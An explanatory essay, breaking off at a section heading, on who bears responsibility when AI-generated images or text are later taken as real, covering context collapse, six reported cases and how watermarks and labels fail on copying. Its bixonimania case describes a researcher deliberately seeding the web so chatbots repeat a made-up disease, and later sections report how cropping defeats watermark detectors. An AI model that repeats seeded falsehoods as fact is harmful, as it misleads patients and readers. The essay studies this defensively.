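# Responsibility for synthetic content that is later taken as evidence

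## Context collapse, and how a made-up picture becomes evidence

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with an AI model. People make it for many harmless reasons, and a generated picture is often just a joke among friends. Trouble can start later, if someone copies the picture out of the setting where everyone knew it was generated, and strangers take it as evidence that a real event happened. By then several people and at least one company have contributed to the mistake, and law and moral philosophy offer more than one way to divide the responsibility among them.

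In an invented example, Ana uses an image model to make a picture of her town's road tunnel under water. She sends it to eight friends with a caption that calls it an AI joke. One of them, Ben, posts the picture publicly without the caption. Carla, a stranger to Ana, believes the tunnel has flooded and shares the post. The road authority closes the tunnel for two hours.

The tunnel was dry. Ana told her friends the truth about the picture, Ben left out some words but wrote nothing false, and Carla believed what she passed on. Yet drivers lost two hours, and it seems odd to say nobody is responsible. How responsible are Ana, who made the picture for a laugh, Ben, Carla, and the company whose model drew the water?

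### Audiences that used to be separate

Sociologists studied what happens when separate audiences mix long before image models existed. Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), described people as actors who adjust what they say and do to whoever is watching. An office worker talks one way in a meeting and another way over drinks afterwards, which works as long as the two audiences stay apart. Joshua Meyrowitz applied the idea to broadcasting in *No Sense of Place* (1985), arguing that radio and television removed the barriers between social situations. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, retell his example of Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power activist, who used one style of speech with black audiences and another with white ones. On television Carmichael had to choose one, and he kept the style he used with black audiences,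 which alienated white viewers.

danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, brought this thinking to the internet. A thesis that boyd wrote at the MIT Media Lab in 2002 described "collapsed contexts", and talks in the next two years applied the phrase to Friendster, an early social network on which gay men, geeks and regulars of the Burning Man festival discovered that they were all using the same site. Wesch (2008), in *Context Collapse*, made a similar point about the webcam: the person who speaks into one faces, potentially, almost everyone they have ever known. The phrase that stuck was context collapse. It means the merging of audiences that were once separate, so that a message meant for one reaches others who lack what they need to understand it.

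Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they thought they were talking to and got 226 replies from 181 users. They didn't seek a representative sample, and the replies can't show how common any attitude is, but they do show that people who cannot see their readers imagine them. One user thought of a room filled with friends. The real readers could be anyone, partly because reposting carries a message to new audiences. Marwick and boyd noted that people often alter a message when they repost it, that the reference to the original can drop out, and that users also paste messages into other channels, which is a fair description of what Ben did.

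Unlike the Twitter users, Ana didn't have to imagine her audience, because she had picked it. Marwick and boyd draw the same contrast between an email, whose sender lists the recipients, and a public tweet. Ana's message reached exactly the people she meant it for, so the collapse in the tunnel case began when Ben copied the picture. A reader might object that anyone who sends a digital picture knows how easily it spreads. In a 2013 literature review on The Society Pages, Davis and Jurgenson repeat boyd's list of what sets online content apart: it persists, it is easy to replicate, it can reach a crowd as easily as a friend, and strangers can search for it. Ana presumably knew all this in a general way, but it is harder to say whether such general knowledge is enough for blame.

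The harm also falls mainly on people other than the speaker. Carla ends up with a false belief and the drivers lose their afternoon, while Ana suffers very little. Most writing on context collapse instead concerns harm to the speaker, as when a boss sees an employee's party photograph. Frost-Arnold comes closer to this kind of case in *The Epistemic Dangers of Context Collapse Online*, because she treats the merging of audiences as a threat to what people can know as well as to how they present themselves.

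In 2014, Davis and Jurgenson divided context collapse into two kinds: context collusion, which is deliberate, as when a couple invites relatives, colleagues and old school friends to the same wedding, and context collision, which is accidental, as when someone makes a joke about a person who turns out to be listening. Ben's post is hard to classify because it was a collusion for Ben, who chose a public feed, but a collision for Ana, who neither chose it nor took part in it. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom wrote about a position rather like Ana's in *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight*, which concerns news outlets that put people's tweets in their stories. McMillan Cottom asked whether a person who consents to posting in public has also consented to being a public persona, but Ana had not consented even to the posting.

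Davis and Jurgenson's labels depend on whether somebody meant to merge the audiences, which is a separate question from whether they meant to deceive anyone. Ben may have wanted to make more people laugh and assumed that everyone would get the joke, or he may have hoped that some people wouldn't.

Szabla and Blommaert, who studied Polish communities in Belgium and the Netherlands, object that the idea of context collapse assumes earlier communication was simple, with clear audiences and clear situations. Old photographs support their point. In 1871 the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert staged and pasted together scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. Some sixty years later, long before the internet, a historian took the montages for real photographs of staged events. The main changes since then are in speed and reach, and a similar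 mistake can now happen within seconds.

Context collapse merges more than audiences. In *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)?*, Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues (2024) studied 127 teenagers in South Korea, Spain and the UK and concluded that it has four dimensions: audiences flatten, time is distorted, meaning becomes unstable as other users remix and reinterpret a post, and purposes conflict because the same platform serves personal and commercial ends. Pagh (2020) similarly describes whole practices running into one another in a single context. The writer Nicholas Carr, in *From context collapse to content collapse* on the blog Rough Type, argues that this mixing of content matters more than the mixing of audiences. A newspaper kept its war reports, sport and recipes on different pages, and readers knew from the page how to take each item. In a feed they arrive in one stream, in one format,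 with the same buttons underneath. Carr offers no measurements, but his observation fits Carla's case well, since she saw Ana's joke in a place where people also post traffic warnings.

Philosophers used to model a conversation as a game of baseball, with known players, known rules and a shared scoreboard. In *Conversation and Context in an Online World*, an essay reposted by Philosophy News, the philosopher Lucy McDonald says that online conversation is more like playing baseball in a busy park where other people are playing cricket, softball and rounders on the same grass. In her example, a Briton who supports the politician Andy Burnham posts "Burn, baby, burn!" during a heatwave. A few friends enjoy the pun, an environmental group sees a joke about global warming, and an American reads a call to burn books. McDonald adds that people can move a remark from one game to another. Ben did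 this to Ana's picture, and in its new setting it counted as a report.

### Why a picture counts as a reason to believe

If Ben had posted the sentence "the tunnel is under water", Carla might have wondered who he was and how he knew. The picture made those questions seem unnecessary because it looked like a photograph, and a camera records light from whatever is in front of it. If the tunnel is dry, a photograph of it shows a dry road, whatever the photographer hopes or believes. A viewer who sees water in a photograph can therefore infer that there was water in the tunnel. But Ana typed a request, and the model produced an image from patterns it had learned in training. The state of the tunnel that day made no difference to the result. A viewer who takes her picture for a photograph will still infer that the tunnel flooded, although it never did.

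Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes photographs special. Kendall Walton held that to look at a photograph is literally to see the thing in it, so anyone today can see Queen Victoria's dog Looty, who was photographed in 1865. Few fully accept this. Dan Cavedon-Taylor argues more modestly that a photograph gives the kind of knowledge eyesight gives, and people believe it unless they have a reason not to, while a painting works like testimony, because the viewer depends on the painter's skill and honesty. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the difference with Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. Rini had visited the temple and felt that something in the painting was off, but couldn't say what. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted the temple from an angle that doesn't exist.

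On this account, Ana's picture belongs with the paintings. A viewer could learn about the tunnel from it only by relying on her word, which was the caption. Without the caption, viewers had no sign that they should treat the picture as a painting. Captions matter for real photographs too. A photograph of the tunnel in a flood ten years ago, posted without its date, would have fooled Carla just as well. So a picture can mislead without AI, but the model let Ana make one without waiting for a flood or having any skill in faking photographs.

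Rini's main claim is that recordings act as a backstop to testimony. Sometimes they correct it, as when, after months of denials, the Oval Office tapes showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate inquiry. More often their effect is indirect, because people speak more carefully about public events when a recording may exist. This helps to explain the road authority's decision. A phone call about a flood is testimony, and a careful duty officer would look for something to check it against. A picture looks like the kind of evidence used for that check, so the authority may have felt that it already had confirmation.

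Rini's fear for the future runs the other way, towards too little belief. Once people know that recordings can be fakes, a politician caught on tape can cry "deepfake", and recordings sink to the level of one more piece of testimony. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, makes a related argument in terms of information. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, sums it up: the spread of deepfaked video makes video in general less reliable evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives one way to make this exact:

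odds of a flood, given the picture = odds of a flood beforehand × (chance of such a picture if there is a flood ÷ chance of such a picture if there isn't)

Suppose that the tunnel floods one day in a thousand, and that a convincing picture circulates on half of the days when it does. If fakes are hard to make, and one turns up on only one dry day in ten thousand, the fraction in brackets is 5,000, and somebody who sees a picture should be about 83% confident of a flood. If fakes become easy to make, and one turns up on one dry day in a hundred, the fraction falls to 50, and the right level of confidence falls to about 5%. The figures are invented, but they show how much the right level of confidence depends on how common fakes are, which no single viewer can observe. Carla trusts the picture as much as people reasonably could when fakes were rare.

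The same arithmetic applies to the next real flood. Taken on its own, a genuine photograph of it will also deserve about 5% confidence, and people who ignore it will be reasoning correctly. *Real Fakes* concludes more generally that fakes can suppress true beliefs as well as promote false ones, and can weaken a person's grounds for a belief even when it is true.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that Rini and others have overstated the threat from deepfakes because they misdescribe why photographs deserved trust. On this view, people never relied on the camera alone, but also on rules about how to take, edit and publish pictures, and on penalties for breaking them. The history supports this surprisingly well. Newspapers in the late nineteenth century freely retouched and combined photographs, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote "Everybody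 'fakes'". Press photographs became trustworthy once journalists began to treat faking as a disgrace. If Habgood-Coote is right, deepfakes reduce the value of recordings as evidence, as Fallis says, without changing what kind of evidence recordings are.

Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. In 2023 it was fair to say that most deepfakes were crude and that good ones took skill, computing power and large sets of images, but Ana needs only one sentence. The point about norms holds up much better, though it is difficult to apply here. The norms that rescued press photography bound a profession whose members had editors and could lose their jobs, whereas Ben has no editor and no job at stake. Still, if trust in pictures rests on how people make them and pass them on, then those people can be answerable to everyone who relies on the practice, and we can ask Ben why he dropped the caption.

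### Who is involved, and what "responsible" means

Ana is the generator, the person who uses a model to make the content. The provider is the company that builds or offers the model and sets the terms for its use. Ben and Carla are sharers, as is anyone who passes content on, from a private user to a broadcaster or a public official. The platform is the service where Ben posted the picture and Carla found it. The audience is everyone who sees the picture, including the road authority's staff, who acted on it. These roles overlap. Carla was in the audience before she was a sharer, and a single company can run both the model and the platform.

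Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, report on a voluntary framework that divides the roles a little differently. It comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and it names builders, creators and distributors, which correspond roughly to provider, generator and platform. Its two kinds of distributor are services that mostly publish their own material and services that mostly host other people's, so a private person like Ben has no obvious place in it, even though his act was the decisive one. Leibowicz and Cardona also recommend that creators label even artistic work, since it may cause harm that nobody intended. Ana labelled hers, but the first copy lacked the label.

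The word "responsible" has at least three meanings, and arguments about AI content often go wrong by switching between them. In the weakest sense, it means having caused something, as when people hold a storm responsible for a fallen tree. Ana is responsible for the closure in this sense, because it wouldn't have happened without her picture. Ben and the provider are too, as is Carla if her post was the one that reached the authority. Because so many people can be causes, finding that someone was one settles little.

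Blame also depends on what a person knew or ought to have known, and on what they could reasonably have done instead. Ben knew the picture was fake and Carla didn't, which is a large difference even though they did much the same thing.

Responsibility can also mean owing a repair, which is a duty to compensate or at least to put things right. This duty often comes with blame, but it doesn't have to. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail may cause a crash without being to blame for it, and an insurer who had no part in the crash may have to pay. If Ben had meant to cause a panic and nobody had believed him, he would deserve blame but have no damage to repair.

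Repair in the tunnel case may have little to do with money, but somebody has to tell the road authority, post a correction where Carla's followers will see it, and get the picture taken down or labelled. Even if Ana is not to blame for the closure, she could still owe some of this work once she learns what has happened, because only she and her friends know for certain that the picture is a joke.

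## Six cases in which synthetic content was taken as real

Ana's tunnel is invented, but in December 2025 Britain's railway operator stopped trains because of a picture much like hers. This is one of six cases from 2023 to 2026 in which people took made-up content as real or lost sight of its purpose. All six became news because somebody noticed the mistake. Jokes that everyone understood and fakes that nobody has spotted yet are missing, so the six cases can't show how often such mistakes happen.

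### Pictures of an arrest that never happened

In March 2023, when possible criminal charges against Donald Trump were in the news, Eliot Higgins used the image model Midjourney to make pictures of New York police officers wrestling Trump to the ground. Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists known for checking whether online pictures and videos are genuine. He posted the pictures in a Twitter thread and said there that they were AI-generated. *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think* (Lajka and Marcelo, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes his explanation that he was "really just casually showing" how well and how badly Midjourney rendered real scenes. The pictures began to form a story as he wrote prompts, so he finished it.

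Higgins had no need to hide anything, and the pictures themselves showed signs of being synthetic. In some, Trump wears a police officer's utility belt, and in others the hands and faces are visibly wrong.

But the label was in the text of the thread, and anyone could save the pictures without it. An Instagram post presented some of them as genuine and got more than 79,000 likes. People can like a post without believing it, and the report doesn't identify the poster, so it is impossible to tell how many viewers were fooled or whether the poster was. Shirin Anlen of Witness, a human rights organisation that works on visual evidence, told the reporters that a clear label in the original post isn't enough, because other people so quickly reshare the pictures without it.

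Users of Community Notes, Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking project, later added context to some of the tweets, and fact-checkers working with Meta, which owns Instagram, marked some copies as "false" or "missing context". Nobody reported a harm as definite as a closed railway line. The clearest penalty fell on Higgins, who said Midjourney had locked him out of its server because of the pictures. The company didn't answer reporters' questions. If Higgins was right about why he was locked out, the provider punished the one person in the chain who is known to have labelled the pictures, and it had no such power over the Instagram account. Higgins thought social media companies should build tools to detect AI pictures, which would move much of the work to the platforms.

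### A satire on the president's own account

Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, who run the Los Angeles firm EyeMix Visuals, wanted to find out whether they could make a video in eight hours with an AI tool named Arcana. They chose their subject after hearing President Trump propose forcing Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into a "Riviera of the Middle East". Their video shows Trump dancing at a gaudy resort in Gaza, banknotes raining on Palestinian children, and Trump sunbathing shirtless with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump posted it on Truth Social in February 2025.

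AlterNet's *'Insane': Makers of 'Trump Gaza' video say it was 'satire'* summarises an interview the makers gave to NBC News. They said they had wanted "an internal laugh", had shared the video with only a few people, and didn't know how it had reached the president. Mel Gibson, the actor Trump had appointed as a special ambassador to Hollywood, had seen an earlier version but didn't answer when NBC asked whether he had passed it on.

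AlterNet doesn't mention an AI label, but few people would mistake the video for news footage anyway. The makers' friends saw the resort as mockery of the plan, but when the president posted the same video, it looked like an advertisement for the plan. The video became, at most, evidence of what the president wanted, not evidence that an event had happened. It was fairly good evidence of his wishes, since he had chosen to post it.

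Vromen complained that Trump had "stolen our content" and used it out of context, and said that the two had never meant to be "a propaganda machine". Yet in the same interview he called the imaginary resort a "gazillion times better" than Gaza as it stood. If one of the satirists partly liked the idea, it is hard to insist that the president misread the satire. Jonathan Yunger, Arcana's chief executive, called Trump's decision to post the video as his own one of the most insane things he had ever seen. But he thought that the video broke no law and that what people did with it was up to them, an answer that assigns the provider no responsibility. Reports of the affair record no measurable damage, though the makers lost control of their work and ended up explaining it to NBC.

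### A broken bridge in Lancaster

Late on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. Soon afterwards, a picture that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall destroyed spread on social media. According to Misbar's *UK Rail Disruptions After AI Generated Image Bridge Collapse Circulates* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and bridges, learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge so engineers could inspect it.

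The bridge was intact. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, the line stayed closed for about an hour and a half, and 32 passenger and freight trains ran late. The BBC sent a reporter to the bridge. GDN Online reports that a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which helped identify spots that might have been altered.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the picture. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) blames a "prankster", but two weeks after the event the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin remained unverified and that no formal investigation had begun. The timing makes a deliberate hoax seem likely, but it also fits a joke about a collapsing bridge, sent to a few friends after the earthquake. If the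 picture ever had a caption like Ana's, no trace of it has been found.

A spokesperson for Network Rail complained about "the creation and sharing of hoax images" and the cost to the taxpayer, without distinguishing the person who made the picture from the people who spread it. CMS asked who should pay for inspections and refunds after such a scare, but did not answer.

In a written answer to the House of Lords on 22 December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public". Staff stopped the trains, sent people to look, and meanwhile compared the report with CCTV, drivers' accounts and data from sensors on structures. On this account, Network Rail handled the picture as testimony and never took it as proof.

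The trains stopped anyway, because an operator that thinks there is only a 5% chance of a broken bridge will still stop them. Ignoring a true warning could kill people, while acting on a false one delays trains by an hour or two. This matters for blame because the harm, an hour and a half of delay, didn't depend on anyone being gullible.

### A sharpened frame from Minneapolis

In January 2026, US immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security said Pretti had approached officers with a handgun. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone and an agent taking Pretti's gun from the holster on his belt.

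Somebody put a frame of grainy video showing Alex Pretti through an AI model. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Briceño, 2026), suggests that a user had asked the model to "enhance" a screenshot. The model made the picture sharper than the video by adding detail that the camera had not recorded. The object in Pretti's right hand now looked like a gun, and a kneeling officer had no head. PolitiFact uploaded the picture to Gemini, Google's AI model, and found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures its tools create or edit.

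The person who made the picture is unknown. If Briceño's guess is right, that person may only have wanted a clearer view of a disputed shooting. Unlike Ana, who knew that her picture was fiction, someone who asks a model to sharpen a photograph may believe that the new details were there all along, and so may be the first person the picture misleads. Briceño notes a similar case from earlier that month, after an immigration agent shot Renee Good, also in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the AI model on X, to reveal the agent's face, and it produced a different person's face.

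Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, was among those who shared the sharpened frame, posting it without a caption in reply to statements by Trump's officials. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, then displayed what appears to be the same picture in a Senate floor speech condemning the killing. The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says that this picture also contained a headless agent. Meanwhile, some social media users cited the altered image to claim that Pretti had held a weapon. People thus used the picture as evidence both that an armed man had threatened officers and that officers had killed a man who was no threat.

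After users on X demanded an apology, Durbin's office said that staff "didn't realize until after the fact" that someone had "slightly edited" the picture, and that it regretted the mistake. "Slightly" understates the change, since the picture had a missing head. PolitiFact had published its check two days before Durbin posted the speech, and the watermark was detectable all along, but a hidden mark helps only people who have a reason to look for it. The mistake was also needless, because the genuine footage supported Durbin's argument better than the altered frame. The real videos served as a backstop in Rini's sense, since anyone who compared the frame with them could see what the model had changed.

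### A watermarked clip on the evening news

Three weeks later, on 15 February 2026, *heute journal*, the flagship news programme of the German public broadcaster ZDF, ran a report on ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. One clip showed supposed ICE officers separating a mother from her children. It carried a visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI generated images* (2026) reports that, according to ZDF, a version of the story broadcast two days earlier had been accurate, and an update introduced the misleading material.

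The update contained a second misleading clip, real but old, of a police officer leading a child away. heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* traces it to 2022, when a teenager had threatened a school shooting. According to Brussels Signal (2026), an outlet hostile to ZDF, the presenter Dunja Hayali had just warned the audience that not all the ICE videos on social media were genuine.

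ZDF's explanation changed over the week. At first, heise online reported, the broadcaster said that it had used the clip intentionally and that only the missing label was a "technical error". According to Brussels Signal, ZDF reasoned that real and AI-generated pictures both contribute to the climate of fear that the report described. This defence has some merit, because a labelled clip could have been an honest example of the fakes in circulation. But without a label, the clip appeared to show a real arrest.

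ZDF apologised and cut the clip from the report, and by the end of the week it had dropped its defence. It said the clip should not have appeared without a journalistic reason and a label, nobody had checked the second clip's origin, and the programme's final editors should have noticed the AI material. It recalled the correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, whom it held responsible. Bettina Schausten, the editor-in-chief, called the damage "considerable" and said the credibility of ZDF's reporting was at stake.

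Nobody has said who made the Sora clip, or whether it began as a political fake, a piece of fiction or an experiment with a new tool. The public argument was entirely about the journalists, probably because the clip still had a watermark showing it was made with AI when it reached the newsroom.

### A disease that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, set out to get large language models to present a made-up disease as real. She teaches students how these models work, and found that few of them understood where the training data comes from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to leave a trail of "breadcrumbs" from a loose mention of a condition to its appearance in the models' answers. Much of the training data comes from Common Crawl,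 a non-profit that copies large parts of the web, so she only had to put something online.

Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that haven't been peer-reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, published under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), went online on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May. She doesn't say whether an AI model helped to write any of this, so the originals may not be synthetic content in the strict sense, though the chatbots' answers about them certainly were.

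The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the university doesn't exist. The second preprint describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and acknowledges the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in "advanced trickery". It sorts patients into skin types Q and Z, though the scale runs from I to VI, and gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that at least one of the preprints included the words "This entire paper is made up".

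But most of the jokes were in the body of the text. The second preprint's abstract, which many readers and databases see first, reports in ordinary scientific prose a randomised trial with a significant result. Only the skin types and the odd wavelengths might make a hurried reader suspicious.

Chatbots soon began describing the disease. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first answers came in April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. At most one preprint was online by then, and only for a few days, so the blog posts probably contributed to these answers. Some answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to users who had only described symptoms. In the latter cases, Osmanovic Thunström says, the chatbots suggested likelier explanations such as conjunctivitis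 and allergies before bixonimania.

The doctors Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then repeated the claim in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. They found that patients with longer screen time had more severe darkening, and in discussing this they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, citing the second preprint. The disease fitted their data, which may be why nobody checked the source more carefully. Their reference list prints the preprint's full title, which ends by describing the trial as having "an r-BS design". Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the disease look even more real to the models because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, though she offers no measurement of that effect.

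The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. In April the preprint server withdrew both preprints, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" in its notice on *Bixonimania*. No report describes harm to a patient. Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted physicians and patients beforehand to make the experiment as harmless as possible. She says the result surprised her because she had expected some kind of filter to catch the preprints, and she now worries that people with worse motives could use the same method.

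### Where the cases differ

Nobody knows who made the content in the Lancaster, Minneapolis and ZDF cases, or why, so any test of responsibility that begins with the maker's intention is hard to apply to them. Where the makers are known, they took different precautions. Higgins relied on a label, and Osmanovic Thunström on planted clues and advice from doctors. Avital and Vromen relied on their choice of friends, as did Ana, who also wrote a caption.

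Labels often fall off synthetic content, but in these six cases only Higgins's clearly did. The Sora watermark, the hidden mark in the Minneapolis frame and the jokes about Sideshow Bob were all still there when the content reached the people who relied on it. A more durable mark would have helped with Higgins's pictures, and a visible one might have helped Durbin's staff, but the content ZDF used already had a visible mark.

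The sharers who missed these marks included a senator's staff, a national newsroom and a medical journal, all of which had more time and better means to check than Carla did. Unlike the anonymous sharers, they corrected themselves in public. How quickly a correction came depended partly on how easy the facts were to check. Engineers could go to the bridge and see that it was standing, but nobody can confirm that a disease doesn't exist by visiting one place, and bixonimania went uncorrected for nearly two years.

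The chatbots are unusual among the sharers in the six cases. Ben can be asked why he dropped Ana's caption. A chatbot that repeats the diagnosis without mentioning the fifty made-up individuals has no motive for the omission, so the question passes to the companies that trained it and chose its training data.

| Case | Purpose | Marking | Point of failure | Type of sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's arrest, 2023 | Showing what Midjourney could do | Statement in the thread | Copies left the statement behind | Unidentified Instagram account |
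| "Trump Gaza", 2025 | Satire for a small circle | None reported | The joke disappeared on a new account | The president |
| Lancaster bridge, 2025 | Unknown | None found | A safety rule required a stop even on a doubtful report | Unidentified social media users |
| Pretti frame, 2026 | Unknown, perhaps a clearer view | Hidden watermark, visible errors | Nobody checked before the speech | Retired general, senator's office |
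| ZDF clip, 2026 | Unknown | Visible Sora watermark | The newsroom added no label and final editors missed the watermark | Public broadcaster |
| Bixonimania, 2024–26 | Test of AI models | Jokes and plain statements in the text | Chatbots and authors repeated the claim without the clues | Chatbots, medical researchers, a journal |

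## What happens to labels and watermarks when content is copied

Ana's caption was text in a chat message, separate from the picture file. When Ben saved the picture, his phone saved only the file, so the caption was left out without his deleting anything. If Ana's image model had marked the file itself, he probably copied that mark too. Whether Carla ever saw any sign of that mark depended on the provider, the platform, and what happened to the picture before it reached her.

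### Four kinds of mark

Captions can hold the most information, since Ana could use hers to explain that the picture was a joke. People also notice them. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, and observed them browsing AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Participants often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied on titles and comments instead. But a caption stays with the picture only if people share the whole post, for example with a share button. If someone saves the picture and uploads it again, the caption is lost.

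A visible watermark is a logo or a few words drawn into the picture that any viewer can read. It survives screenshots and compression, though cropping can remove it. Some providers leave the choice to the user. According to its help pages, OpenAI will add one if the user asks for it in the prompt.

Signed metadata is a record stored inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. The program that makes a picture records its own name and other details, computes a short code from the picture's data, and signs the result with a secret key. Software can then check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record or the picture. Companies have called these records tamperproof, which is fair in the sense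 that the check detects alterations. Camera makers can sign photographs in the same way. However, a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and that file looks like any ordinary picture.

A hidden watermark is a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. Google's version is SynthID, the mark that PolitiFact found in the sharpened frame from Minneapolis. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, alongside the C2PA metadata. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata holds more detail but is easily lost, while the watermark holds less but is more likely to survive a screenshot. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Gemini still recognised Google's pictures after the visible watermark was gone.

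| Mark | What it can show | Who can read it | After a screenshot | After compression or cropping | After reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Anything, including the purpose | Anyone who sees the post | Stays only if it is in the shot | Unaffected | Stays with a share button, gone if someone uploads the file again |
| Visible watermark | Usually the name of the tool | Anyone who looks | Stays | Survives compression, but a crop can cut it off | Stays unless someone removes it |
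| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Tool, time, editing history | Anyone with checking software | Gone | Often gone | Depends on the platform |
| Hidden watermark (SynthID) | Which company's tools were involved | Anyone with the right detector | Often survives | Heavy compression or cropping can destroy it | Often survives |

Detectors can also miss hidden watermarks in copied images. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector could miss the watermark in a photograph of a screen. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's watermark, Content Seal, on 40 pictures from Meta's own image model. According to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, the detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Those crops were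 severe, but people often trim pictures before posting them.

A duty officer who wanted to check Ana's picture would also need to pick the right detector, because most recognise only their own company's content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026) audited thirteen providers. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the others caught every image from its own company's tool. Google's check runs inside the Gemini chatbot, and Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) describes how Gemini missed a video's watermark because the tester had first uploaded an image without one in the same chat. The fact-checkers advised opening a new chat for every item.

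Even a correct result gives only limited information. OpenAI warns that its checker can't establish who made a picture, why, or whether someone is presenting it in the right context. An officer who found the mark in Ana's picture would learn that the picture hadn't come straight from a camera, but not whether the tunnel was dry, and an officer who found no mark would learn almost nothing.

### How often platforms show the marks

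Carla would not have run a detector. For people like her, the system depends on platforms reading the marks when someone uploads a file and displaying a label next to it. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn all promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials in this way.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file included Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, but viewers had to click to open the description containing it, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI. One clip can't show how often a platform fails, but eight removals out of eight are unlikely to be chance. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition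 behind Content Credentials. A Google spokesperson said that adoption would take time.

In a larger test released the same month, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

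In March 2026 Indicator repeated its labelling test on more than 200 new items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that hadn't improved. EU rules on marking AI content began to apply in August, so the current rates may be higher.

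Much of this failure is technical. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the standards body for news metadata, compares the marks each company writes with the marks each platform reads. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard, while Meta put its notice in an older type of metadata. Instagram read the older type but apparently not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. So in March, if Ana had made the joke with Meta's model and Ben had posted it on LinkedIn, nobody would have seen a label. The same joke made with OpenAI's model would have been labelled there, and neither of them could reasonably have known about the difference.

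The audits probably also overstate how well the system works in practice, because the testers uploaded files straight from the generator. Ana's picture went through a messaging app first, and other pictures are screenshotted repeatedly and lose metadata.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, reached a similar view after a case about a fake video of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), it called on Meta to show users at scale where media came from and to write separate rules for AI content.

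### Copies without their marks

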